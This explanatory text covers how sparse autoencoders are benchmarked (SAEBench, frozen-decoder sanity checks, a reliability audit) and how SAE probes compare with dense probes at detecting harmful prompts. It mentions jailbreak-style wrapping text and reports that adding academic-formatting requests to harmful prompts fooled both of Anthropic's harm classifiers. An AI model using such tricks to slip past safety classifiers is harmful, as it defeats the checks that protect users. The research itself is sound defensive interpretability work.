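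A system can have a property without storing it anywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the example of a chess program that tends to bring its queen out early. The description is accurate and predicts the program's moves, but no line of its code contains that rule, and the habit emerges from the rest. If a language model were deceptive in this way, a complete dictionary might have no latent for deception. Even a full list of features would then fail to rule out dangerous behaviour, contrary to the hope behind the 2022 definition.

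Some representations also don't divide into single directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) shows that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use it to calculate with dates. An SAE can cover a circle with few or many latents, starting anywhere on it. No covering is the correct one, so SAEs with different seeds or sizes would learn different latents even with perfect training.

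Supporters of the feature view can accept this by widening the definition of a feature, so that the circle counts as one feature with two dimensions. The list would then contain shapes as well as directions, and cosine similarity would no longer be enough to check it. They can reply to Dennett's example that a habit with no direction of its own must still arise from computations on things the model does represent. Researchers might find the habit by tracing those computations, but not by reading the list.

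Another fallback is that latents are meaningful only in groups. Korznikov and colleagues object that this would undermine the usual ways of using SAEs, because people individually label, steer with and remove latents.

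## Running the SAEBench suite and testing the suite itself

Each of these tests covers one property of an SAE, and their results often conflict, so a researcher comparing two designs has to run several. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines eight tests into a suite that takes one to two hours per SAE. Most earlier papers had argued for new designs mainly from the curve of reconstruction error against L0. Two 2026 studies examined whether the suite's scores can be trusted. One froze parts of an SAE at random values to see whether the scores would fall, and the other scored SAEs whose quality was known in advance.

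### Eight metrics in four groups

The suite sorts its metrics by the property they are meant to measure:

- Reconstruction: loss recovered, plotted against L0.
- Interpretability: an automated interpretability score based on detection.
- Concept detection: sparse probing and feature absorption.
- Disentanglement, meaning whether separate concepts have separate latents: RAVEL, spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation and unlearning (removing a body of knowledge from the model).

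Sparse probing starts from texts labeled for a concept, such as the author's profession. It finds the k latents whose average activity differs most between texts with and without the label, then trains a classifier on those latents alone. Karvonen and colleagues focus on k = 1, which shows whether any single latent captures the concept.

The interpretability score has a high baseline. For each latent, the judge sees 10 random passages and 4 that activate the latent. A judge that said that none of the 14 activate the latent would be right about 71% of the time, so a score of 0.84 is only about 0.13 above the baseline.

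Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs. Five are the ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs described above. The other two are the Gated SAE, which computes separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, and p-annealing, which gradually makes the sparsity penalty more like a count of active latents. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. They were all trained on activations from the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B or the much smaller Pythia-160M, using the same 500 million tokens in the same order. The main results come from Gemma because several metrics need a model that represents professions, spelling and similar concepts well.

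### Changing one fact about Paris

RAVEL, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether an SAE separates different facts about the same thing. For example, Gemma normally answers that Paris is in France and that people there speak French. The test measures whether researchers can use the SAE to change Gemma's answer about the country to Japan while its answer about the language stays French.

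1. Researchers run the model on sentences about Paris and Tokyo, and encode the activations for each city's name with the SAE.
2. They train a mask that selects which latents to change. It learns from 7,000 examples, half of which reward changing the chosen attribute and half of which reward leaving the others alone.
3. They copy Tokyo's values for the selected latents into the encoding of Paris, decode the result, and put it back into the model.
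4. They check how the model now completes sentences about the country and the language.

RAVEL's cause score measures how often the chosen attribute changes as intended, and its isolation score measures how often the other attributes stay the same. The overall score is their average, so an SAE that scores 0.60 on cause and 0.80 on isolation gets 0.70. The test covers cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender).

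An edit that did nothing would score 0 on cause and, if the SAE reconstructed the activations perfectly, 1 on isolation. Its overall score would be 0.5, which is a more sensible floor than 0. Karvonen and colleagues report 0.87 for a supervised method that can choose its own directions instead of using an SAE's latents. Trained SAEs for Gemma's middle layer score around 0.7, roughly halfway between the floor and the supervised method's score.

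### Removing a concept from a classifier

An SAE can succeed on RAVEL even if it spreads a concept over many latents, because changing a few important ones may be enough to change the model's answer. The suite's two new metrics are stricter because they test whether setting latents to zero removes the concept, which requires finding all the latents that carry it.

Spurious correlation removal, or SCR, begins with a deliberately biased classifier. Researchers take short biographies of professors and nurses, and train a classifier to tell the professions apart using only male professors and female nurses. The classifier can't tell which difference matters, so it learns to use gender as well as profession. They then find the latents that contribute most to a separate gender classifier, set them to zero, and test the biased classifier on a balanced set that includes female professors and male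 nurses. The score is

(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

Suppose the biased classifier gets 65% right on the balanced set and an unbiased one gets 95%. If removing the gender latents raises the biased classifier to 80%, the score is 15 / 30, or 0.5. An SAE that splits gender across hundreds of latents will score low because most of them remain after the removal. An SAE that mixes gender and profession in the same latents will also score low, since removing them destroys information the classifier needs. The method adapts one by Marks and colleagues in which a person chose the latents. The suite chooses them automatically and repeats the test for eight pairs, four of professions and four of product categories. For the product categories, the misleading signal is whether a review is positive.

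Targeted probe perturbation, or TPP, doesn't need a biased dataset. Researchers train one classifier for each of several classes, such as accountants, architects and dentists. They set the latents most relevant to dentists to zero and measure how far each classifier's accuracy falls. After repeating this for every class, they calculate

TPP = average fall for the targeted class − average fall for the other classes

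If removing the dentist latents lowers the dentist classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the other classifiers' accuracy by 4 points on average, that class contributes 0.16. A high score means the SAE separates the classes. A score near zero could mean the removal affected all classes equally or not at all.

Both metrics depend on how many latents researchers remove. Karvonen and colleagues tried removing from 5 to 500 and used 20 for their main results, because a person could still inspect that many by hand. The ranking of designs was stable between 5 and 50 latents but did not hold at 500.

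### Which sparsities and baselines to run

Many of the scores change with L0 even when the design stays the same. If a new design were tested at an L0 of 160 and an old one at 40, the new one might win on TPP just because it is less sparse. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend training several SAEs of each design, with L0 values spread between 20 and 200, and comparing whole curves of score against L0. The competing designs should use the same data and settings. Having several points also makes it easier to tell a real improvement from noise.

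Their charts also include a baseline from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. For sparse probing, they compare latents with single coordinates of the residual stream. One coordinate of Gemma's middle layer gives an accuracy of 0.65, while the best single latent of a typical SAE gives a little over 0.7.

Simple methods outperform SAEs on several of the suite's tasks. Karvonen and colleagues kept those tasks to compare SAEs with one another across many properties. Scoring best on the suite therefore shows that an SAE is better than other SAEs, which is a weaker claim than that it is useful.

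### How the choice of metric changes the winner

Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, so anyone comparing only reconstruction would have rejected them. But with L0 between 40 and 200, they led on five of the eight metrics: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. They led by 30 to 40% on absorption and SCR.

| What the researcher compares | What comes out ahead |
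|---|---|
| Reconstruction, L0 below 100 | BatchTopK |
| Reconstruction, L0 from 100 to 500 | Nearly a tie, with ReLU and p-annealing behind |
| RAVEL, SCR, TPP or absorption, L0 from 40 to 200 | Matryoshka |
| Probing with one latent, any L0 | ReLU with L0 above 200 |
| Gated against p-annealing, on reconstruction | Gated |
| Gated against p-annealing, on absorption | P-annealing |
| Dictionary size, on automated interpretability | The largest |
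| Dictionary size, on absorption | The smallest |

Surprisingly, ReLU had the best single latents for detecting labelled concepts at an L0 higher than most researchers use, even though it is the oldest design and the worst at reconstruction. The differences on this metric were small, however, and Karvonen and colleagues say it does little to distinguish the designs.

Dictionary size creates a more serious conflict between metrics. As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, reconstruction and automated interpretability scores improved for every design. Absorption got worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, and most designs also did worse on SCR. The larger public Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2, with up to a million latents, also did better on reconstruction and automated interpretability but worse on absorption, SCR and TPP.

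Karvonen and colleagues attribute the decline to feature splitting. If a larger dictionary divides gender into many narrow latents, removing 20 of them leaves more of the concept behind. Matryoshka SAEs may avoid this because their nested groups keep some latents general. The decline mostly persisted when researchers removed more latents, so the fact that 20 latents are a smaller share of a larger dictionary can't fully explain it. Insufficient training could also contribute, since every SAE was trained on the same number of tokens, so each latent in a larger dictionary had fewer examples.

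No sparsity level was best on every metric either. Sparser SAEs tended to be easier to interpret. Reconstruction, RAVEL, TPP and absorption improved with higher L0, and RAVEL and TPP scores were best above 400, well outside the usual range. SCR and sparse probing often peaked at intermediate values. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

SAEBench also does not combine its metrics into one score, because any weights would be arbitrary and people want SAEs for different purposes. The metrics also have different scales. A typical SAE might score 0.85 on sparse probing with five latents and 0.03 on TPP with ten, so doubling the TPP score would raise a simple average about as much as a 0.03 gain in probing accuracy.

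The ranking may not carry over to other models. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR didn't appear in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because the smaller model represents the tested concepts less clearly. A design's score therefore depends partly on the model the SAE is trained on.

### SAEs with random parts

A suite can separate SAE designs consistently without measuring whether any of them learned the model's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first released in February 2026, tested this by preventing parts of an SAE from learning. Scores that measure what an SAE learns should drop sharply under this restriction.

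Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines by restricting either the decoder, which holds the latents' directions, or the encoder, which decides when they are active:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change. The encoder trains as usual.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions, but they can move a little. After each training step, any direction whose cosine similarity with its starting point has fallen below 0.8 is pulled back to that limit.
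- The frozen encoder has random weights that never change, so each latent responds to a random pattern. Training can adjust only how strong the pattern must be to activate the latent, and the decoder's directions.

They trained the baselines alongside ordinary SAEs with the same data and settings. In the paper's main comparison, at an L0 of 160 on Gemma 2 2B, the baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability and ordinary SAEs scored 0.90. The baselines scored 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 on RAVEL, compared with 0.72.

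These figures come from different baselines, so they match less closely than they appear to. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, averaged over three seeds.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
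| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No baseline matches the trained SAE on every metric. The frozen decoder comes close on probing but does badly on RAVEL, while the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. The frozen encoder is behind on all the metrics. Its latents are also much harder to explain, and only about 30% score above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5.

Probing a single coordinate of the residual stream in the same layer already gives an accuracy of about 0.65. Even the trained SAE improves on that by only 0.07, while the frozen decoder improves on it by 0.04 and the other two baselines by almost nothing. On RAVEL, the frozen decoder scores 0.55, barely above the 0.5 that an edit with no effect would score.

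Korznikov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a later layer of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B, where trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 on RAVEL and the baselines between 0.48 and 0.52. These scores are probably weak evidence about SAEs, because by the later layers a model has often copied information about a city to other tokens, so editing the activations for the city's name no longer changes the answer.

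Across all the models and designs tested, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. With only three seeds, a real difference may not reach significance. It is fair to say that the best baseline on each metric "nearly matched" the trained SAEs, but trained SAEs usually did better than the baselines.

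### What could explain the near-match

Part of the explanation is that sparse probing and automated interpretability don't use the decoder. They depend only on when latents are active, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder, so it can learn to detect French text and then represent it with a random direction. A good score on these metrics is therefore evidence about the encoder, not about whether the decoder's directions are right. The frozen encoder is the stricter baseline for these metrics, and it did worse on both.

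The soft-frozen decoder's results need a different explanation, since it scored well on RAVEL, which does use the directions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any of the 73,728 starting directions is close enough to reach a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the SAE must be combining nearly random directions efficiently instead of finding features.

But a latent doesn't need to reach a feature to be partly aligned with it. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. If r is the starting direction and f is a feature perpendicular to it, both of length 1, training can move the latent to

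0.8r + 0.6f

which has a similarity of 0.6 with the feature. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. So a soft-frozen latent can learn a good deal about a feature, and calling the decoder random overstates how little it can learn.

Tighter limits weaken this objection without removing it. With a limit of 0.95, a latent that starts perpendicular to a feature can reach a similarity of only 0.31. At that limit, the RAVEL score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64, while variance explained fell from 0.79 to 0.69. The scores are therefore fairly insensitive to how well the directions align, although a similarity of 0.31 is still far above chance.

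A large dictionary also helps the baselines. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with a concept by chance, and a probe will pick them out. RAVEL allows even more freedom because its mask can combine many latents, so an edit may succeed even if the latents individually mean nothing.

Ordinary SAEs may also learn less than people assume. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE already explained 0.80 of the variance, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting points. Most of the improvement in reconstruction had therefore come from small adjustments. This observation led Korznikov and colleagues to try the soft-frozen decoder, though they present the mechanism as a hypothesis.

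Korznikov and colleagues also use their results for five latents to answer the objection that latents are meaningful only in groups. With five latents, the best baseline was 3% to 8% behind the trained SAE, depending on the model and design. This doesn't settle the matter, because the gap in the table above grew from 0.03 with one latent to 0.05 with five, and a concept might need more than five.

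The experiments support Korznikov and colleagues' narrow conclusion that high scores on these metrics don't prove that an SAE has found the model's features. They call the work a critique of evaluation, and it leaves open how much trained SAEs have learned. The trained SAE was the only one near the top on every metric, so a full set of scores is better evidence than any single score.

### Shuffled decoders and a perfect dictionary

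Three months later, David Chanin, who had worked on SAEBench, examined six of its metrics more systematically in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). As a supplementary check, Chanin damaged a good SAE in two ways. One version kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder, so each latent had another latent's direction. The other had random weights throughout, with a threshold chosen to give about the same L0 as the original.

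The original was a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 latents. The audit included sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. SCR and TPP each removed ten latents.

| SAE | Sparse probing | sae-probes | Automated interpretability | SCR | TPP | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
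| Random weights | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

Shuffling the decoder ruins an SAE as a dictionary, but both probing metrics and the interpretability score stayed the same, which confirms that these metrics test only the encoder. SCR, TPP and RAVEL all fell, although TPP's original score was already low and varied by 0.03 between runs.

The fully random SAE scored lower than the trained SAE on all six metrics. The metrics can therefore distinguish a trained SAE from one that has learned nothing, but they often can't distinguish it from one in which only some parts could learn, like the baselines in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Someone who assumed a floor of 0.5 could mistake the random SAE's probing score of 0.74 for a sign of learning. Its interpretability score of 0.69 is close to the 0.71 that a judge would get by rejecting every passage.

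Another test used SynthSAEBench, the synthetic data with 16,384 known features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on it and compared each SAE's benchmark scores with how well its latents matched the true features. He also built an oracle SAE, whose decoder holds the first 4,096 true directions and whose encoder returns their true activity, so a valid metric should rank it first.

Sparse probing did reasonably well. For single features that the SAEs had room to learn, its rank correlation with the true match was between 0.49 and 0.76, depending on how many latents the probe used. But it was poor at separating good SAEs from very good ones. With 16 latents, accuracy was above 0.99 for nearly every trained SAE, though their match to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

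SCR ranked the perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Among the trained SAEs, SCR scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the true match with 10 latents removed, but −0.64 with 500 removed, so the better SAEs tended to get worse scores at 500. A likely reason is that a good SAE needs only one or two latents for a concept. Once those are gone, every further removal damages something else, possibly the concept that the classifier should keep. An SAE that spreads the concept over many latents benefits from more removals.

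At 10 latents, TPP was almost uncorrelated with the true match (−0.03). It tracked the SAEs' quality better when the test used features too rare for the SAEs to have learned, which suggests that it measures something other than how well they separate the features they have learned.

This test can't be applied to automated interpretability or RAVEL, because synthetic features have no meaning to explain and there is no language model to edit. Sparse probing's good result also depends on the data. When Chanin made features more frequent or more variable in strength, sparse probing scores tracked SAE quality even on features outside the dictionary. SCR was even less stable, with correlations ranging from 0.90 to −0.10 across versions of the synthetic data, though each altered version had only five trained SAEs.

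### Noise and training

A metric can be valid on average and still be too noisy to compare two SAEs. Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. If two SAEs have been evaluated once each, the smallest difference that he counts as reliable is

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.9s

where s is the standard deviation of the five scores. The √2 is there because both SAEs' scores contain noise, and 2.78 is the usual statistical multiplier for 95% confidence with only five runs. For sparse probing with one latent, s was 0.009, so a difference below about 0.035 could be noise. The gap of 0.03 between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder would fall below this threshold if each had been evaluated once.

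For TPP with ten latents, s was 0.010 and the average score was 0.025, so the smallest reliable difference is about 0.04, which is larger than the average score.

Chanin also followed four quite different SAEs through 1.5 billion tokens of training. Scores should rise as an SAE trains, and most did, but SCR with ten latents fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. TPP rose with few latents removed, but fell for all four SAEs with 50 or more removed. Someone relying on these scores could conclude that training made the SAEs worse.

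The table combines these results. The noise figures are for a public Gemma SAE with about 65,000 latents.

| Metric | Smallest reliable difference | Detects a shuffled decoder | Agrees with known features | Rises with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.004 | No | Only the related sparse probing was tested | Yes |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.035 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Automated interpretability | 0.016 | No | Not testable | Yes |
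| RAVEL, overall score | 0.004 | Yes | Not testable | Yes |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.031 | Yes | Sometimes | Not for BatchTopK |
| TPP, ten latents | 0.04 | Barely | No | Yes |

Chanin advises against using SCR and TPP, and recommends reporting reconstruction, both kinds of probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's overall score. RAVEL's separate cause and isolation scores are much noisier than the overall score, which averages them. Their errors largely cancel in the average, probably because the mask sometimes does better at changing the target attribute and sometimes at protecting the others.

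Even the recommended metrics were poor at distinguishing similar SAEs. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three seeds for each. Only seven of 34 scores differed between versions by clearly more than the noise. Four of these were basic measurements such as reconstruction error, and the others were RAVEL's overall score and sae-probes with one and with five latents. The average rank correlation between metrics was also lower for the four Matryoshka versions, at 0.08, than for the quite different SAEs, at 0.44. Most papers that propose improvements to SAEs report differences closer to those between the Matryoshka versions.

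The audit weakens some of SAEBench's findings, including Matryoshka's lead, since SCR and TPP supplied two of its five wins. SCR still correlated positively with quality at the 20 latents used in the original comparison, but it is a poor basis for a claim by itself. Matryoshka's lead now rests mainly on absorption and RAVEL. Chanin didn't audit absorption because it diagnoses a particular fault. The finding that larger dictionaries separate concepts less well also loses some support, but the absorption results still support it, as does the earlier result that latents in larger dictionaries miss more of the cases they should cover.

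The audit used only one language model to test changes during training, and real features may differ from the synthetic ones. But a metric that scores a worse SAE above a perfect one is flawed whatever real features are like.

### A minimum protocol

Together, the three papers suggest a procedure for anyone who claims that a new SAE design is better:

1. Choose the metrics before seeing the results, and match them to the claim. Probing and automated interpretability can support claims about when latents are active. A claim about their directions also needs a test that uses the decoder, such as RAVEL.
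2. Train the new design and at least one established design on the same data in the same order. Use several L0 values between 20 and 200, and more than one dictionary size.
3. Train all three frozen baselines with the same settings. Give the frozen decoder random directions that follow the overall spread of the model's activations, which makes it a stronger baseline, and start the other two from uniformly random directions.
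4. Score a copy of the new SAE with a shuffled decoder and a fully random SAE with the same L0. These need no training, and they reveal each metric's floor and whether it uses the decoder at all.
5. Report reconstruction, sae-probes, automated interpretability, RAVEL's overall score and absorption separately. Leave out SCR and TPP, or at least don't rest the claim on them.
6. Repeat each evaluation with several seeds, and retrain the SAEs as well if the designs are similar. Ignore differences smaller than the noise.
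7. Before relying on a new metric, check on synthetic data that it puts a perfect SAE first.

A small team can do this. One new design, one established design and three frozen baselines, each trained at five L0 values, make 25 SAEs. Two more seeds per design at a single L0 add 10. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 GPU to train each SAE, so training all 35 would take around 420 hours for one dictionary size. The evaluations take under two hours per SAE.

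## Comparing sparse autoencoders with simple probes at detecting concepts

To find out whether SAEs are useful, and not just which SAE scores best, researchers have to compare an SAE with a simpler tool on the same task. They have often chosen detection, such as deciding whether a prompt asks for something harmful, because the simpler tool takes little compute and the results are easy to compare.

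### Dense and sparse probes

A probe is a classifier trained on a model's activations. The usual kind, a dense probe, gives every dimension of the activation vector x its own weight. With logistic regression, it computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where p is the estimated probability that the concept is present, and the weights w and the bias b come from labelled examples. For Gemma 2 9B, w has about 3,500 entries.

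An SAE probe does the same with latents in place of x. A k-sparse probe uses k latents, and a single-latent probe is the case where k = 1. As in SAEBench's sparse probing, researchers usually choose the latents whose average activity differs most between positive and negative examples. This crude rule can pass over the best latent. Suppose latent P has an activity of 1 on every positive example and 0 on every negative one, while latent Q has an activity of 10 on 30% of the positive examples and 0 on everything else. The differences in average activity are 1 for P and 3 for Q, so a single-latent probe would use Q, even though P is a perfect detector.

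The main studies score probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector such as P scores 1. Q ranks 30% of positive examples above the negatives and ties on the other 70%, so it scores 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.65.

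AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold for raising an alarm, but like the detection scores for explanations, it can make a detector of rare events look better than it is. If only one prompt in 10,000 were harmful, a probe with an AUROC of 0.999 could still raise about ten false alarms for each harmful prompt it caught.

On data like the training set, an SAE probe is unlikely to beat a dense probe trained directly on x, because the SAE discards some of the information in x. Researchers had more hope for SAE probes on out-of-distribution data, meaning data unlike the training set. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained why in March 2025. A probe can learn noise specific to its training examples, spurious correlations that disappear in other data, or the true signal. Enough data removes the noise but not the spurious correlations. If harmful intent is a simple combination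 of concepts such as danger and violence, and the SAE has a latent for each, a probe restricted to a few latents should pick those. A dense probe is freer to use subtle cues that don't hold in other data.

### Detecting harmful requests to Gemma

Smith and colleagues tested this on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their training set mixed harmful requests with ordinary harmless ones. The out-of-distribution set came from other collections and included prompts that sound harmful but aren't. In both sets, they wrapped some harmful requests in text meant to stop the model from refusing, and paired some harmful-sounding texts with instructions that made the task harmless. The out-of-distribution set used types of wrapping text and instructions that did not appear in training. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

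The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. Single latents did worse, although the best one sometimes came close on out-of-distribution prompts. Probes with five or more latents did nearly as well as the dense probe. (The write-up's summary gives about 20 as the number needed to fit the training set.) These k-sparse probes were almost perfect on familiar kinds of prompts, but their performance dropped more than the dense probe's on new kinds, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

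The team suspected that its SAEs were at a disadvantage because they had been trained on the chat model's activations on ordinary web text, which included no conversations in which the model wrote the replies. So the team fine-tuned the SAEs by continuing their training on chat data. This improved the best single latents and closed about half of the gap to the dense probe. Training new SAEs on chat data from scratch worked about as well, and adding the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference.

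To find out how much the SAEs themselves contributed to the weaker results, Smith and colleagues also trained dense probes on the reconstructions x̂, which can use everything the SAE preserved rather than just a few latents. With the original SAEs, these probes scored 0.0018 below probes trained on the raw activations for familiar test prompts and 0.048 below them for out-of-distribution prompts. Fine-tuning the SAEs reduced the out-of-distribution gap to 0.039. The SAEs had therefore lost information that mattered mainly for out-of-distribution prompts.

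The experiment covers one concept in one model, and the dense probe scored so high that an SAE probe could at best tie with it. The result still counts against SAEs, because the team had picked a task that people care about and on which it expected SAEs to have an advantage. The team gave the result as one of several reasons for making SAE research a lower priority.

### Testing SAEs as an addition to the toolkit

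Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a wider comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which shares two authors with the DeepMind study. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. The questions range from easy ones, such as whether a text contains the phrase "living room", to hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They ran the main experiments on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core results on Llama 3.1 8B.

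The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents from SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 or a million in total. The baselines were five methods applied to the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, decision trees and a small neural network.

With so many methods, some SAE probe will win on some datasets by luck. Suppose two probes are equally good, but chance gives each one's test score a standard deviation of 0.02. If researchers always report the higher score, it will average about 0.011 above the true level, so adding the second probe appears to help. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by choosing methods on validation data, as someone building a detector would. They chose the best of the five ordinary methods and recorded its test score. Then they added the SAE probes, chose again, and measured the SAEs' contribution as the change in test score.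 If the choice moved from a method with a test score of 0.89 to an SAE probe with one of 0.87, the SAEs' contribution was −0.02.

With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. This was expected, so the main tests used four harder conditions.

| Condition | What varied | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Best choice with and without SAE probes |
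| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | Best choice with and without SAE probes |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | Logistic regression against one SAE probe |
| Changed data | 8 datasets with altered test examples, such as translations | Logistic regression against one SAE probe |

The last two rows use a direct comparison because the validation data there does not represent the test data well. SAE probes did not improve results on average in the first three conditions, and they often did worse than logistic regression on changed data. The selection procedure picked SAE probes for up to 40 datasets in a condition, so good SAE probes were not simply overlooked.

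A few months earlier, in a post covering about 60 datasets, the same researchers had recommended SAE probes for cases with little data or unreliable labels. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels explain that some of the SAEs' wins on noisy datasets had come from comparing the highest test scores. When they had to choose on validation data instead, they couldn't reliably tell when the SAE probe would be better, and they concluded that the earlier wins were probably chance. Other advantages disappeared when they built stronger alternatives. They write that they had wanted SAEs to win, which makes it less likely that they neglected the SAE side of the comparison.

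The study's main weakness is that it used one layer for every dataset. A commenter on the *Takeaways* post objected that the model might represent a concept with a few features at a different layer. At the layer studied, a dense probe could make up for the lack of such features by combining many weakly related ones, but a sparse probe couldn't. One of the researchers agreed in principle but expected it to make little difference.

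### Reading the whole prompt

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, published by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic in October 2024, provided the most favourable evidence for SAE probes. They trained classifiers on model-written prompts to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to biological weapons, then tested them on several more model-written sets and one written by people. They described the work as preliminary.

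Their most important choice was to use every token of the prompt. For each latent, they took its highest value anywhere in the text (max-pooling). On the machine-written prompts, a classifier built on these values did about as well as one built on raw activations, or slightly better. On prompts translated into other languages or written in an encoding such as base64, it had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. But raw activations did better on the prompts written by people.

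Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the raw activations were at a disadvantage because the Anthropic team had pooled them the same way as the latents, taking each dimension's maximum across the prompt. This method suits latents better because a latent's highest value shows that its pattern occurred somewhere in the prompt, while a single dimension of x usually has no such meaning. If a feature's direction is (0.6, −0.8), a strong occurrence produces a large negative number in the second dimension, and taking the maximum discards it.

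They therefore built a baseline that learns which tokens to read. This attention probe has two learned vectors, q and v, and computes

score = Σₜ aₜ(xₜ·v), with aₜ = e^(xₜ·q) / Σₛ e^(xₛ·q)

The weight aₜ sets how much token t counts, and xₜ·v measures how strongly it indicates the concept. On 60 of the datasets, max-pooling raised the share won by SAE probes from 2.2% to 19.6% when the baselines used only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% when the baselines included attention probes and each side could use either pooled or last-token methods. The Anthropic team had suggested that this kind of pooling might improve both types of classifier.

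This is evidence against the claim that SAE probes have a general advantage, but it isn't a replication of the Anthropic result, since Kantamneni and colleagues didn't have access to that dataset. The two studies also got different results on translated text, where Anthropic's SAE classifier did better than raw activations and the Gemma SAE probes did worse. The SAEs' training data may partly explain this. Anthropic trained its SAEs on extra text about biology, which improved the classifiers on every dataset except the one written by people. The Gemma SAEs had no extra training text on the topics being tested.

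### Finding faults in datasets

All three teams found latents useful for a different purpose, finding flaws in their data. Smith and colleagues found that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, while the harmless ones included questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before running their experiment. Their dense probe might otherwise have learned these cues, so the SAE contributed to its result.

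Anthropic's SAE classifier relied on a latent for requests about academic formatting, which usually appeared in harmless prompts in its training data. Bricken and colleagues added such requests to 300 harmful prompts, in three versions each. Both the SAE classifier and the one on raw activations then rated almost all of them harmless, so the latent had helped the team find a weakness in both. Phrases found by examining the raw activations were much less effective at fooling the classifiers.

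Kantamneni and colleagues found faults in two more datasets. In one, meant to distinguish text by people from text by ChatGPT, a latent that mostly responds to punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. The other was CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The activations of a latent that responds to ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels, and many of the sentences where this happened did look ungrammatical. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority verdict differed from 25% of the labels. Human speakers had disagreed with 13% in an earlier check, so the language models may have been too strict.

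On the sentences where the label seemed wrong, the single latent agreed with the language models most often, followed by a 128-latent probe and then logistic regression. A classifier trained on wrong labels learns some of the errors, but one that uses only a single latent can't fit many of them. Over all the sentences, the three methods had about the same accuracy, so the single latent must have done worse where the labels were right.

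Ordinary probes could find both faults too. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the logistic regression classifier for the ChatGPT dataset over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. Logistic regression also flagged ungrammatical sentences that CoLA labels as correct. But they had noticed the problems through latents first, which was easier because public websites already describe what many latents respond to. A probe also combines all its cues into a single direction, so checking what it responds to most strongly might miss a spurious cue that is only the second or third most important. The speed advantage of latents is plausible, but the researchers report it from their own experience and did not run a timed comparison.

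### Probing results from 2026

Newer SAE designs have not clearly changed the outcome. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Their 113 datasets have since become a common test, and the sae-probes metric in SAEBench is based on them.

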